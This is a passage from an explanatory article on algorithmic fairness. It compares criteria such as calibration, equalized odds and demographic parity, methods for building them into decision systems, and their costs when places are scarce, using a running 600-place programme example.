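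$$P(D=1 \mid J=j,\, G=g)\ \text{equal across groups, for every } j.$$

If $J$ is whether someone would benefit, the condition is equalized odds. If nothing justifies unequal outcomes, it becomes demographic parity. If $J$ is the score, filling the 600 places from the highest score down satisfies it. So the manager, the applicant from B and the person who counted five places to one were disagreeing about $J$, or what justifies unequal outcomes.

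The applicant can also appeal to envy, because she would prefer A's true positive rate to her own group's. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) establishes conditions under which envy-freeness is equivalent to equal error rates. But claims belong to individuals, and a group rate is an average over individuals whose chances can differ. If the programme equalised true positive rates by admitting a third of A's high scorers, a high scorer in A who would benefit would have a one in three chance of a place, while a low scorer in A who would benefit just as much would have no chance.

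### Does only calibration survive?

Hedden (2021) defends the manager's position in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. He examines eleven criteria and argues that fairness requires none of them, except perhaps calibration within groups. He asks only whether predictions are unfair to individuals because of their group, not whether the resulting decisions are just.

His argument uses coins. Everyone receives a random coin, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method uses the label as the score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. This method ignores the rooms, and no other method can be expected to do as well. Suppose the first room has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. The second has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and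 10 with coins labelled 0.4. The coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coin lands heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Average score, heads people | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, tails people | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Share of "heads" predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
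| Share of people with a "heads" prediction | 60% | 50% |

Calibration holds, and the other ten criteria all fail. They fail because the first room has clearer cases. The base rates are equal, since ten people in each room get heads. Hedden argues that fairness cannot require a criterion that a perfectly fair method can violate. Separately, he gives the usual argument for calibration, that a score should mean the same thing whoever it belongs to.

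In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object that a coin's label describes that particular coin, and someone could have found it by tossing the coin many times. Nobody can release a defendant a thousand times to see how often he reoffends, so his score comes from what other people did. They compare a car insurer that sets a price from a customer's own driving record with one that uses the records of similar drivers. They argue that the second insurer fails to treat the customer as an individual, a wrong that other considerations can outweigh, as when a doctor in an emergency relies on group statistics to save a life. But if such predictions need a justification, one condition might be that the harm from errors falls proportionately on different groups, and equalized odds might be the way to check.

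That "might" matters, because the reply shows only that the coin example leaves the question open. Hedden also gives a second version, in which the system predicts something like reoffending from ordinary features and only the room assignments are random. Those predictions could well rest on other people's data, but it is still hard to see how anyone is treated unfairly because of their room.

A better reply is that race and sex affect people's lives, unlike a randomly assigned room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a problem of "evidentiary unfairness", in which disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay a loan have trouble showing it. The 190 people in B who would benefit from the programme but have a score of 10% could well be in this position. Hedden can answer that the unfairness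 then lies in society rather than in the prediction. He would often rather fix it elsewhere, through tax or legal reform or separate cut-offs, much as a city might pair a congestion charge with a tax cut for low earners instead of complicating the charge. But he also accepts that harmful consequences can be a good reason to modify a fair algorithm, which is a major concession for anyone designing a constraint on decisions.

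Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticizes calibration within groups, the criterion that Hedden does not reject. People belong to many groups at once. Suppose that half of the 1,900 low scorers in B live in the city and have a 15% chance of benefiting, while the other half live in the countryside and have a 5% chance. A score of 10% is calibrated for B as a whole, but it is too low for the city half and too high for the rural half. An official who knows only that the scores are calibrated by group still cannot tell how likely a particular applicant from the countryside is to benefit. Calibration within every possible group would solve this, but only a perfect predictor achieves it, because one possible group consists of exactly the people the system gets wrong.

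Defenders of calibration could reply that they care only about certain groups, such as those defined by race and sex. That is reasonable, but they need a moral argument for choosing those groups, and appealing to what a score "means" does not provide one. Hu argues that other group criteria have the same problem when people use them to support claims about fairness to individuals.

### Belief, action and the cost of a mistake

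Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, thinks that fairness usually concerns what an official does, whereas calibration helps the official decide what to believe about a person. She would therefore compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives across races instead of calibration. A court that jails some harmless people to stop some dangerous ones is judging how bad each mistake is, and it should make the same judgment for every race.

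In the 600-place example, the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate is 0.42 in A and 0.04 in B. The programme looks far more willing to overlook people in B, although it applied one cut-off to everybody. Because the ratio depends partly on base rates, Hellman treats a gap as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. The gap might come from biased data, or from a system that compounds an earlier injustice. Hedden agrees that a violated criterion can be evidence of unfairness, so the two are closer on this point than their conclusions suggest.

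Her preferred remedy is a more accurate score, even if designers have to use race to get it. Housing instability, for example, may predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants, and a model can account for this only if it has data on race.

How much an error matters morally also depends on its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical case in which COMPAS is used to offer prisoners helpful services. A higher false positive rate for Black prisoners would then mean that more of them received help they did not need, which is not the harm ProPublica objected to. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. On his view, fair treatment means giving equal weight to the risk and harm of errors for each group, so the cut-offs should differ if the same mistake harms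 one group more.

A standard formula makes the link between costs and cut-offs exact. Let $c_{FP}$ be how much worse a false positive is than a correct rejection, and $c_{FN}$ how much worse a false negative is than a correct selection. With calibrated scores and no limit on places, the best cut-off is

$$t = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

If missing someone who would benefit is four times as bad as wasting a place, the cut-off should be 20%. If it is nine times as bad for members of B, because they have fewer alternatives, their cut-off should be 10%. People who dispute the cut-offs are then disagreeing about how much people lose, which evidence can at least inform.

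### Starting from the worst off

Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, bases his rule on John Rawls's principle that social and economic inequalities must benefit the least advantaged members of society. He argues that an institution should find out which kind of error most affects the welfare of the worst-off group and start with the fairness measure that tracks it. For loans, he chooses false positives, because people who cannot repay end up in debt. For lung cancer diagnosis, he expects false negatives to matter more, as long as doctors confirm a positive result before starting treatment.

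Buijsman applies the rule to an experiment with mortgage data, in which a fairness method raised the number of approved Black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494. Their average loan fell from about $258,000 to $164,000, but he is more worried that the overall false positive rate rose by 362%. If many of the new borrowers could not repay and the group ended up poorer, the less equal system was better under this rule. But in jobs and education, Rawls gave priority to fair equality of opportunity, and Buijsman thinks demographic parity may be the best practical way to promote it, even if it means somewhat less accurate decisions.

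The rule gives fairly definite advice, but it needs forecasts of long-run welfare that, as he admits, institutions often lack. It also gives only loose support to the measures it selects, because Rawls's principle is about how well the worst off do, not how they compare with others. If a lender halves bad loans to poor borrowers and cuts bad loans to rich borrowers by 90%, the result is an improvement under this principle, even though the gap in false positive rates may have grown. People can also dispute who the worst off are. In medicine, Buijsman would prioritize those disadvantaged in society generally over those in the poorest health, so Vera's and Tom's incomes might matter more than her condition or his age.

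### When meeting the measure defeats its purpose

Weerts and colleagues ask whether forcing a system to satisfy a measure that matches an institution's moral aim will achieve that aim. They have in mind Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The answer depends on why the groups differ and on who gains from being selected.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. It makes sense as a response to unjust circumstances, such as worse schools, if the groups have equal innate potential and selection benefits everyone selected, as a job interview might. Preventive treatment with severe side effects doesn't benefit everyone who receives it. If poor nutrition has made a disease more common in one group, equal treatment rates would deny treatment to some of the people whom injustice has already made ill.

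Sometimes the records show a difference between the groups that does not exist. If biased managers have marked down all women's appraisals by about the same amount, lowering the cut-off for women by that amount corrects the mistake. But if doctors overlook a disease in one group because it often causes no symptoms there, treating more members of that group does little good unless someone can tell which of them are ill.

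A constraint on cut-offs works worst when the model is less accurate for one group. Moving a cut-off exchanges one kind of error for another but cannot supply missing information. Equalising both error rates may then require adding random mistakes to the decisions about everyone else.

The levelling-down objection, which philosophers associate with Derek Parfit, is that if equality is good in itself, harming the better off is good in one respect even when nobody gains. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), argue that many fairness methods level down by default. For example, a cancer test can reach equal error rates by missing more tumours in the group it used to serve best. They prefer to set a minimum standard of performance for every group and try to raise the groups that fall below it. Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas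 of Fairness Conflict?*, reports Pleiss and colleagues' result that satisfying even compatible fairness measures can require worse performance for one group with no improvement for any other.

Fixed capacity changes the argument, because a place that one person loses can go to someone else. The programme could equalise true positive rates at 31.25% without leaving places empty by taking 250 high scorers from A, all 100 high scorers from B and 250 low scorers from B. Compared with filling the places from the top, 25 more people in B benefit and 125 fewer in A. This is not levelling down, since some people gain, but anyone who defends it must explain why one success in B is worth five in A. A history of injustice towards B might be a reason. Weerts and colleagues make a similar contrast between job interviews, where missing a candidate from one group makes room for another, and disease detection,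 where a missed diagnosis helps nobody.

Even where nobody gains, Larry Temkin and other egalitarians can reply that equality is one value among several, so levelling down can be better in one respect and still wrong overall. Similarly, on Broome's account, if nobody gets the drug, Vera's and Tom's claims are equally unmet and neither can complain of unfairness, but the hospital has let people die for no reason. So a fairness constraint should never be the only thing a hospital checks.

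Hardt and colleagues had a more practical defence, which Raghavan repeats: an institution that must equalise error rates has an incentive to collect data that predict well for every group. Levelling down would then be a temporary harm that pushes the institution to improve. This is plausible for a bank that has never tried to learn about some of its customers, but much less so for a hospital where no better test exists. It also does little for patients whose diagnoses get worse in the meantime.

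### Should some of the places go by lottery?

Jain, Creel and Wilson argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely on Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) that systems should allocate scarce goods partly by chance. They build on Broome's idea of claims. A ranking gives a place to someone with a 51% predicted chance of success and nothing to someone with 49%, although slightly different training data might have reversed their order. If the scores cannot show whose claim is stronger, a draw between the two is fairer than a cut-off. Even if both scores are right, choosing people with 49% over people with 51% loses only two successes in every hundred places.

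Lotteries also help when many institutions use the same system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman called Jamila, whom a model rates as a bad risk because a few borrowers with her name happened to default. If ten lenders share that model and apply a fixed cut-off, all ten refuse her. If each gave her an independent 20% chance of a loan, the probability that all ten would refuse her would be about 11%.

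The obvious objection to a draw is waste, and it is a serious one when scores differ by a lot. The 600-place programme could give each of its 4,000 applicants a chance proportional to their score, or give them all the same chance.

| Expected successes | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill from the top | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Chances proportional to scores | 131 | 41 | 172 |
| Equal chances | 60 | 36 | 96 |

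True positive rates move closer together, from 62.5% and 20.8% to about 33% and 17%, and then to 15% each. But both groups have fewer successes at every step. B has fewer even though it gets more places, because most of the extra places go to people with a 10% chance of success. The scores in this example are exactly right, so uncertainty about them can't justify either lottery. A lottery would leave the expected number of successes unchanged only if it were held among people with equal scores, for instance if the programme had 400 places for its 600 high scorers.

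Others object to lotteries on principle. Weerts and colleagues describe the view that a good decision must rest on reasons, and that identical people should get identical answers. A lottery also makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for the result, and people find a coin toss less acceptable as the stakes rise. These objections are weaker when an institution has no real reason to prefer one applicant to another, because a cut-off would then only appear to rest on a reason.

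The method that Hardt and colleagues use to equalise error rates can also randomise decisions about people whose scores fall within a certain band. Weerts and colleagues note that nothing limits the width of this band, which could even cover a whole group. A badly calibrated model may also give middling scores to people who are not borderline cases. To justify a random draw by uncertainty, an institution would have to set the band by how wrong its scores tend to be, not by how much randomness it needs to equalise error rates.

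## How are fairness constraints built into a decision system?

Once an institution has chosen a fairness constraint, designers can build it into the system before training, by changing the data; during training, by changing what the program optimises; or after training, by changing how scores become decisions. An institution that buys a finished system usually has only the last option.

### Before training: reweighting the records

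Reweighting changes how much each past case counts when a model learns from it. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe it as a remedy for records that reflect past discrimination. A case from group $g$ with outcome $y$ gets the weight

$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(G=g)\,P(Y=y)}{P(G=g,\,Y=y)}.$$

Reweighing gives each combination of group and outcome a weight equal to the share of the data it would make up if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the share it actually makes up. In an example from Kamiran and Calders, employers accepted four of five male job applicants and two of five female applicants.

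| | Cases | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, accepted | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| Women, accepted | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |

After weighting, acceptances make up three fifths of the cases for each sex. An ordinary training program can then learn from the weighted records.

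The equality holds only in those records, and the model's decisions can still be very unequal. In the same example, all three applicants for jobs in education were women, and employers rejected all of them. A model that used only the type of job would reject applicants for education and accept everyone else, with or without the weights. It would accept all five men and two of the five women, a wider gap than in the original data. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) tested reweighting on four real datasets and found that it often left substantial disparity.

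When reweighting does change decisions, it may harm the group with the higher base rate. If the 600-place programme reweighted its records and its model could use group membership, high scorers' predicted chance of benefiting would change from 50% to 43% in A and 58% in B. Low scorers' predicted chance would change from 10% to 8% in A and 13% in B. All the high scorers would still rank first, so the same 600 people would get places. But if the programme selected everyone above a fixed cut-off of 45%, it would reject all of A's high scorers, even though their real chance of benefiting is still 50%.

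*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 3,000 simulated datasets. In the worst case, the group with the higher base rate (13.5% against 10%) made up only a fifth of the population. With reweighting, the model missed 6 percentage points more of that group's cases, or about 82 extra cases for every 10,000 members. About three quarters of the improvement in equality came from missing more cases in this group rather than finding more in the other. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an institution that monitored only accuracy would not notice the extra missed cases.

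The simulated records were accurate. If clinics had under-recorded the minority's cases, the group's recorded base rate would be too low, and reweighting might partly correct the error. So designers need to know why the groups differ before they use reweighting, which Amsterdam chose for its welfare system.

### During training: a learner and a penaliser

Agarwal and colleagues build the constraint into training by setting two programs against each other. A learner tries to make few errors, and a penaliser charges it for breaking the constraint. For demographic parity, the procedure is:

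1. The designer chooses how far each group's selection rate may differ from the overall rate, for example by 1 percentage point.
2. The learner finds the model with the lowest total cost, counting both errors and charges. At the start, the charges favour neither group.
3. The penaliser compares the groups' selection rates under that model. It adds a charge for selecting people from the group with the higher rate and a discount for the other group.
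4. The two programs repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither could improve its result by more than a small set amount.
5. The final system keeps all the models from step 2 and picks one at random for each decision.

Suppose the 600-place programme had no limit on places, and missing someone who would benefit counted as three times as bad as wasting a place. At first, the learner selects all the high scorers, who are 25% of A and 5% of B. The penaliser then increases the loss for each selection from A and reduces it for each selection from B. Once the reduction for B exceeds 0.6 of a wasted place, selecting B's low scorers adds less loss than rejecting them, so the learner suddenly selects everyone in B. The penaliser then makes the reduction smaller, and the learner goes back to selecting only the high scorers. Mixing the two models in the right proportions selects every high scorer and gives each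 of B's low scorers a 21% chance, which brings the selection rate in both groups to 25%.

The fairness penalties apply only during training, so the finished system does not need anyone's group as an input. But something in the records has to distinguish the groups. If the programme's records contained nothing but the scores, the only way to satisfy demographic parity would be a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance.

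Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the system's error rate on new cases from the same population is close to the lowest that the constraint allows. With high probability, any disparity on those cases also exceeds the chosen tolerance by at most an amount that typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training cases from group $g$. Halving that amount takes four times as many cases. For equalized odds, the relevant number is how many people in the group have the same outcome, so the guarantee for B's true positive rate depends on 240 people rather than 2,000.

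The method cannot enforce calibration or predictive parity, because these compare people who received the same score or decision, and those people change with every new model the learner produces. It also offers no useful guarantee if the designer asks for contradictory criteria. In tests on four datasets, the method generally did at least as well as reweighting, relabelling past cases, or setting separate cut-offs.

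### After training: separate cut-offs and a coin

Hardt and colleagues' method leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the cut-offs. The designer works out each group's true and false positive rates at every possible cut-off. If the scores are fine-grained, the designer can achieve equal opportunity just by giving each group a cut-off that produces the same true positive rate.

Equalized odds is harder to meet, because every group must have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, and one cut-off per group rarely achieves that. The designer can instead give a group two cut-offs. The system selects everyone above the upper one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and selects people in between at random with a set probability. This lets a group reach pairs of rates that are worse than its best ones, so the designer can choose the best pair that every group can reach.

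The 600-place example has only two score values, so selection depends mostly on lotteries. If the programme fills every place, the best it can do under equalized odds is a true positive rate of 28.6% and a false positive rate of 12.4% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers selected | 208 of 500 | 100 of 100 |
| Low scorers selected | 105 of 1,500 | 187 of 1,900 |
| Selected and benefit | 114 | 69 |

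B's scores are less informative about who would benefit, so the programme has to use A's scores as if they were no more informative than B's. It turns away 292 of A's high scorers and admits 105 of its low scorers, and successes fall from 300 to 183.

Hardt and colleagues compared the criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. A lender with one cut-off for all races would earn 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity would reduce this to 92.8%, equalized odds to 80.2% and demographic parity to 69.8%. Equalized odds costs more than equal opportunity because the lender can't take advantage of its more accurate predictions for white applicants.

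If the original score is nearly as good as possible, the adjusted rule is provably nearly the best that satisfies the constraint. But this assumes that the designer knows each group's rates exactly, when in practice they are estimates from a sample. The official also has to know each person's group at the time of the decision, and using that information may be unlawful.

### Calibration for many groups at once

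Separate cut-offs for A and B do not help smaller groups within them. For example, B's urban and rural low scorers all had a score of 10%, although their real chances were 15% for the urban group and 5% for the rural group.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires scores to be calibrated within every group in a large, overlapping collection. The collection might include every group that two recorded features can define. With forty yes-or-no features, that makes 3,120 groups, and each person belongs to 780 of them. For every group $C$ in the collection and every score $s$, the requirement is

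$$\big|\,P(Y=1 \mid S=s,\ C) - s\,\big| \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. Designers usually exempt combinations of group and score that contain very few people.

A simple algorithm starts with any score and searches for a combination that breaks this rule. It changes those people's scores to their actual outcome rate, then searches again. Here it would raise the scores of B's city residents from 10% to 15%, then lower those of the rural residents to 5%. Each correction reduces the mean squared error by the share of people affected times the square of the change, which is about 0.0006 for the city residents. The error cannot fall below zero, so the corrections eventually stop. Searching thousands of groups takes a lot of computation, and small groups can appear to break the rule by chance.

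Because the scores estimate chances rather than encode a particular decision, an institution can adapt how it uses them when its goals change. If wasted places start to matter more, it can raise the cut-off without retraining the model. If the 600-place programme receives 400 more places, the corrected scores show that they should go to city residents in B, of whom 60 would benefit. The original scores rank all the remaining applicants equally, and about 40 of 400 chosen at random would benefit. Designers can also use the scores to estimate each group's true positive rate at a new cut-off, since adding up the scores of a set of people gives the expected number who would benefit. A model trained to make one decision under one constraint may have discarded the information needed to do these things.

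Multicalibration does not remove the conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

### Predictive parity from calibrated scores

Calibrated scores can also fail predictive parity once someone applies a cut-off. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) gives an exact method for fixing this when the scores take a limited number of values. The paper uses a strict version of predictive parity, which requires the share of people with the outcome to be equal across groups both among those selected and among those rejected.

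For each group, the designer fills places from the highest score down, using a lottery to break ties for the last places. Doing this for every possible number of places gives the best pairs of shares the group can reach. Mixing that selection with a lottery that ignores the scores gives any less extreme pair. The designer then finds the pairs available to both groups. The best one always lies on the edge of this shared region, so the algorithm traces the edge and picks the point with the lowest loss from errors.

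The programme may achieve equality by making worse selections. Suppose again that A's 500 high scorers have accurate scores of 70%, while B's have accurate scores of 50%. If B's selections stay the same, the programme has to lower the success rate among those selected in A to 50%. To do this, it must keep all of A's high scorers and add 250 of A's low scorers by lottery. Only 25 of those added would benefit, and nobody in B would gain anything.

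Benger and Ligett tested their method on credit scores for white and Black borrowers. Without the constraint, 91% of accepted white borrowers and 79% of accepted Black borrowers would repay, as would 20% of rejected white borrowers and 13% of rejected Black borrowers. With the constraint, both groups had the same repayment rates, 91% among those accepted and 23% among those rejected, but accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.8%. A smaller share of loans to Black borrowers would go unpaid, but in both groups a larger share of rejected borrowers would have repaid. On Californian income data, where the scores were only roughly calibrated, the remaining gaps between men and women averaged less than half a percentage point. With more than two groups, there may be no pair of rates that all of them can reach.

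### What the guarantees cover

| Method | What it guarantees | Group needed at decision time? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted training data; no limit on disparity in decisions | No |
| Learner and penaliser | Disparity within the chosen tolerance plus an allowance for sampling error | No |
| Separate cut-offs | Equal rates, if the designer knows each group's rates exactly | Yes |
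| Multicalibration | Scores right on average, within a tolerance, in every listed group | Yes, if a protected trait defines any group |
| Benger and Ligett's method | Predictive parity, if scores are calibrated in each group and a shared solution exists | Yes |

Group fairness constraints guarantee something about group averages, not about any individual's chances, and they cover only the groups the designer names. A system that treats men and women equally, and groups A and B equally, may still treat women in B worse than everyone else.

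The guarantees also assume that future applicants resemble the people in the data. Even if they do, small samples weaken the guarantees. A measured true positive rate of 20.8% could easily be off by 5 percentage points if it is based on 240 people in B who would benefit, and by 16 points if it is based on only 24.

### When separate cut-offs help

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) found that group size mattered a great deal. The study tested the version of Hardt and colleagues' method in Fairlearn, a widely used open-source toolkit, on eight tasks in areas including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. Two of the tasks used the same law school records, so the study had seven independent sources of data. Each combination of task and model counted as one case, for a total of 21.

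In 14 cases, the groups' selection rates originally differed by more than 20 percentage points. Requiring demographic parity narrowed the gap in nine of these and widened it in five. In one of the clearest successes, a law school model's gap fell from 33 points to 1. The method also widened the gap in three of four other cases where it was originally below 5 points.

Most of the failures with large gaps came from how Narla measured the gap, which was the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, however small the groups were. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a single decision could move the Native American rate from 0% to 100%. For one COMPAS model, the gap appeared to grow from 55 to 71 points, but among groups with at least 30 people it fell from 39 to 19. With that minimum size, the method narrowed the gap in 13 of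 the 14 cases.

The last exception was a model of student performance that had almost memorised its training records. Fairlearn had used the same records to choose the cut-offs, which widened the gap from 24 to 36 points when applied to new students. When Narla chose the cut-offs using records the model had not seen, the gap fell to less than 1 point.

The evidence of harm when gaps are small is weaker. All four cases came from two lending datasets, and one of the increases was only a tenth of a percentage point. Narla also changed the goal along with the constraint, because Fairlearn set cut-offs that weighted accuracy equally for people who defaulted and people who did not. In farm lending, the share of businesses that one model predicted would default rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%. Its gap grew from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points but shrank relative to the number of businesses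 flagged. Without a test of the new goal on its own, it is hard to attribute the increases to the fairness constraint.

A ratio can hide the same kind of change. Another lending model originally predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterwards the ratio was almost exactly 1, but only because the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level. It had originally predicted default for less than 4% of borrowers overall, and the actual default rate was 20%.

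### A system the college cannot retrain

Many colleges buy early-warning systems that predict which students will fail or leave, so that advisers can contact them. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined what a college can do about fairness when the vendor controls the model. They could not experiment on a vendor's system, so they built their own from 168,550 student records at a public college in Ontario and treated it as closed. They applied six fairness methods from outside the model and tested them on 42,138 students whose records were not in its training data.

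The paper uses "fairness theatre" for cases where a fairness measure improves while the errors affecting students stay the same or get worse. In the clearest case, one method had to bring true positive rates for different genders within 5 points of each other. A true positive here is a correct prediction that a student will succeed. The method met the limit by predicting success for almost everyone. Among students who went on to fail or leave, the share wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. Advisers would have contacted far fewer of the students who needed help.

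The rates for men and women were already within the limit before this change. The larger gap was with a third category, students whose gender was non-binary or unrecorded, so this group probably caused the change for everyone else. It had only 42 members in the test data, 18 of whom succeeded.

Another method equalised the groups by predicting success for about half of each, so the college would have to contact the other half. With 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. But McConvey and colleagues chose the one-half target themselves. The original model predicted success for about 82% of students, and a target near that figure would have kept the advisers' workload roughly the same.

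McConvey and colleagues implemented two methods for correcting predictions, both of which treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. As a result, both favoured the wrong group when applied to international and domestic students. There were fewer international students, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. One method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised their predicted success rate to 96%. The other raised their rate slightly and lowered the rate for domestic students to 71%. Treating the smallest group as disadvantaged caused no such problem for age or gender, because in both cases that group also had the lowest predicted success rate.

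Even the meaning of "favour" is unclear here, because advisers don't contact students who are predicted to succeed. The original model missed 56% of the international students who went on to fail or leave, compared with 44% of the domestic students who did. The 706 changes raised the figure for international students to 77%. By this measure, international students were already at a disadvantage, and the correction made it worse because it treated a prediction of success as a benefit.

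McConvey and colleagues then set both methods to help the group with the lowest predicted success rate instead. One method made no changes, because other parts of its design also relied on the disadvantaged group being a minority. The other cut the gap in predicted success from 16 points to 9, but the share of struggling domestic students it missed rose from 44% to 50%.

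## What do fairness constraints cost when there is not enough to go round?

A system with no limit on how many people it can select can raise one group's selection rate without lowering the other's. When capacity is fixed and every place is filled, any extra place for group B has to come from group A, as Goethals, Delaney and colleagues point out in *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024). Fixed capacity also changes what happens when an institution follows the advice to level up. If it keeps improving the worst-off group's position by moving places from the better-off group, the two groups will end up equal.

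Capacity also tends to override other considerations when everyone faces the same cut-off. *Operationalizing Fairness* (Singh, Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested a rule that chooses a single cut-off by weighing missed cases, false alarms and the gap in true positive rates between groups. If that cut-off would select too many people, the rule raises it. The capacity limit set the cut-off in over 80% of the configurations tested, whatever the weights. This is partly due to the design, because the weights can only make the cut-off stricter than capacity requires. Still, an institution that wants to fill every place and also change the groups' shares needs separate cut-offs, reserved places or a lottery.

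Most fairness toolkits do not account for capacity, the share of people who can be selected. Goethals and colleagues applied several standard methods to US census income data and then changed the share selected. The gap between groups varied widely, so a model that satisfies demographic parity at one capacity may not satisfy it at another.

### The price of each constraint

The 600-place programme has 300 successes if it fills places from the highest score down. A constraint's price of fairness is 300 divided by the most successes possible under that constraint.

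| Rule | Places (A / B) | Successes (A / B) | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score order | 500 / 100 | 250 / 50 | 300 | 1 |
| Proportional fairness | 500 / 100 | 250 / 50 | 300 | 1 |
| Demographic parity | 300 / 300 | 150 / 70 | 220 | 1.36 |
| Equal opportunity | 250 / 350 | 125 / 75 | 200 | 1.50 |
| Equalized odds | 313 / 287 | 114 / 69 | 183 | 1.64 |
| Max-min fairness | 167 / 433 | 83 / 83 | 167 | 1.80 |

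Two of these rules come from research on dividing resources rather than prediction. Max-min fairness maximises the number of successes per member in the worse-off group. Here the groups are the same size and an extra place always increases a group's successes, so the rule gives both groups the same number of successes. Proportional fairness maximises the product of the two groups' successes.

Goethals and colleagues break the cost of a constraint into two parts, how many places change hands and how much each exchange costs:

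$$\text{successes lost} = \text{places moved} \times (\text{average chance of those who lose a place} - \text{average chance of those who gain one}).$$

Every rule in the table that reduces the number of successes moves places from people in A with a 50% chance of benefiting to people with a 10% chance. Each place moved loses 0.4 of a success on average. Demographic parity moves 200 places and loses 80 successes, equal opportunity moves 250 and loses 100, and max-min fairness moves 333 and loses 133.

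Proportional fairness moves no places from A to B. Taking one place from A would reduce its 250 successes by 0.5, or 0.2%. Giving that place to B would increase its 50 successes by 0.1, which is also 0.2%, so the product of the two groups' successes would not rise. If B's low scorers had a 12% chance of benefiting instead of 10%, the rule would move about 42 places to B.

Bachmat and Livni Navon show that the rule balances total benefit against equality in a particular way. Let $w_i$ be group $i$'s share of the population, $q_i$ its share of the successes and $u_i$ its successes per member, and let $T$ be successes per member overall. Then

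$$\sum_i w_i \log u_i = \log T - \sum_i w_i \log\frac{w_i}{q_i}.$$

Proportional fairness maximises the left-hand side. The last term is a penalty that is zero when each group's share of the successes matches its share of the population. In the example, switching from score order to max-min fairness would remove a penalty of 0.29 but lower $\log T$ by 0.59. Because the formula uses logarithms, the percentage change in the total is what matters, so a rule that eliminates most of the successes greatly reduces $\log T$.

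### When the scores reveal less about one group

Equal opportunity reduced the overall benefit less than demographic parity did on Hardt and colleagues' credit scores, but it reduces it more in the 600-place example. Bachmat and Livni Navon explain when this happens. Suppose that, for every score in the range that matters for selection, a larger share of A than of B scores above it. They prove that max-min fairness then selects at least as large a share of B as of A. If the groups have equal base rates, equal opportunity leads to the same allocation as max-min fairness, so it also selects at least as large a share of B. The programme has trouble finding the right people in B, so each place given to B produces fewer successes, and B needs more places to produce as many successes as A.

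Equal opportunity can reduce a programme's successes by an arbitrarily large factor. For example, a programme might have 600 places for two groups of 60,000 people, A and B, each including 600 people who would benefit. The scores identify all 600 in A, but give everyone in B the same 1% chance of benefiting. Without a constraint, the programme gives all its places to the right people in A and has 600 successes. Under equal opportunity, it gives about 6 places to A and 594 to B, and has about 12 successes, or about one-fiftieth as many. The chance of a place falls from 100% to 1% for people in A who would benefit, and rises from zero to 1% for their counterparts in B. If the groups were ten times as large and the base rate a tenth as high, the constraint would reduce successes by a factor of about 500.

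Proportional fairness avoids this. In the same case it gives each group 300 places, which produces 303 successes and a price of 1.98. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the price is never more than 2 for two groups of equal size with calibrated scores. Proportional fairness chooses the allocation with the largest product of the two groups' successes. Moving from there to any other allocation changes the groups' successes by percentages that add up to zero or less. No other allocation can therefore more than double A's successes, because A would gain over 100% and B could lose at most 100%. The same is true for B, so the total cannot more than double either.

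Their other proposal, achievable equal opportunity, also equalises rates, but it measures each group's successes as a share of the number the group could have if it received every place. The rule leaves out the other people who would benefit, because the programme cannot reach them whatever it does. In the 600-place example, A could have 260 successes with all the places, and B 100. The rule gives 342 places to A and 258 to B, so that each group has about 66% of its maximum. The total is 237 successes, with a price of fairness of 1.27.

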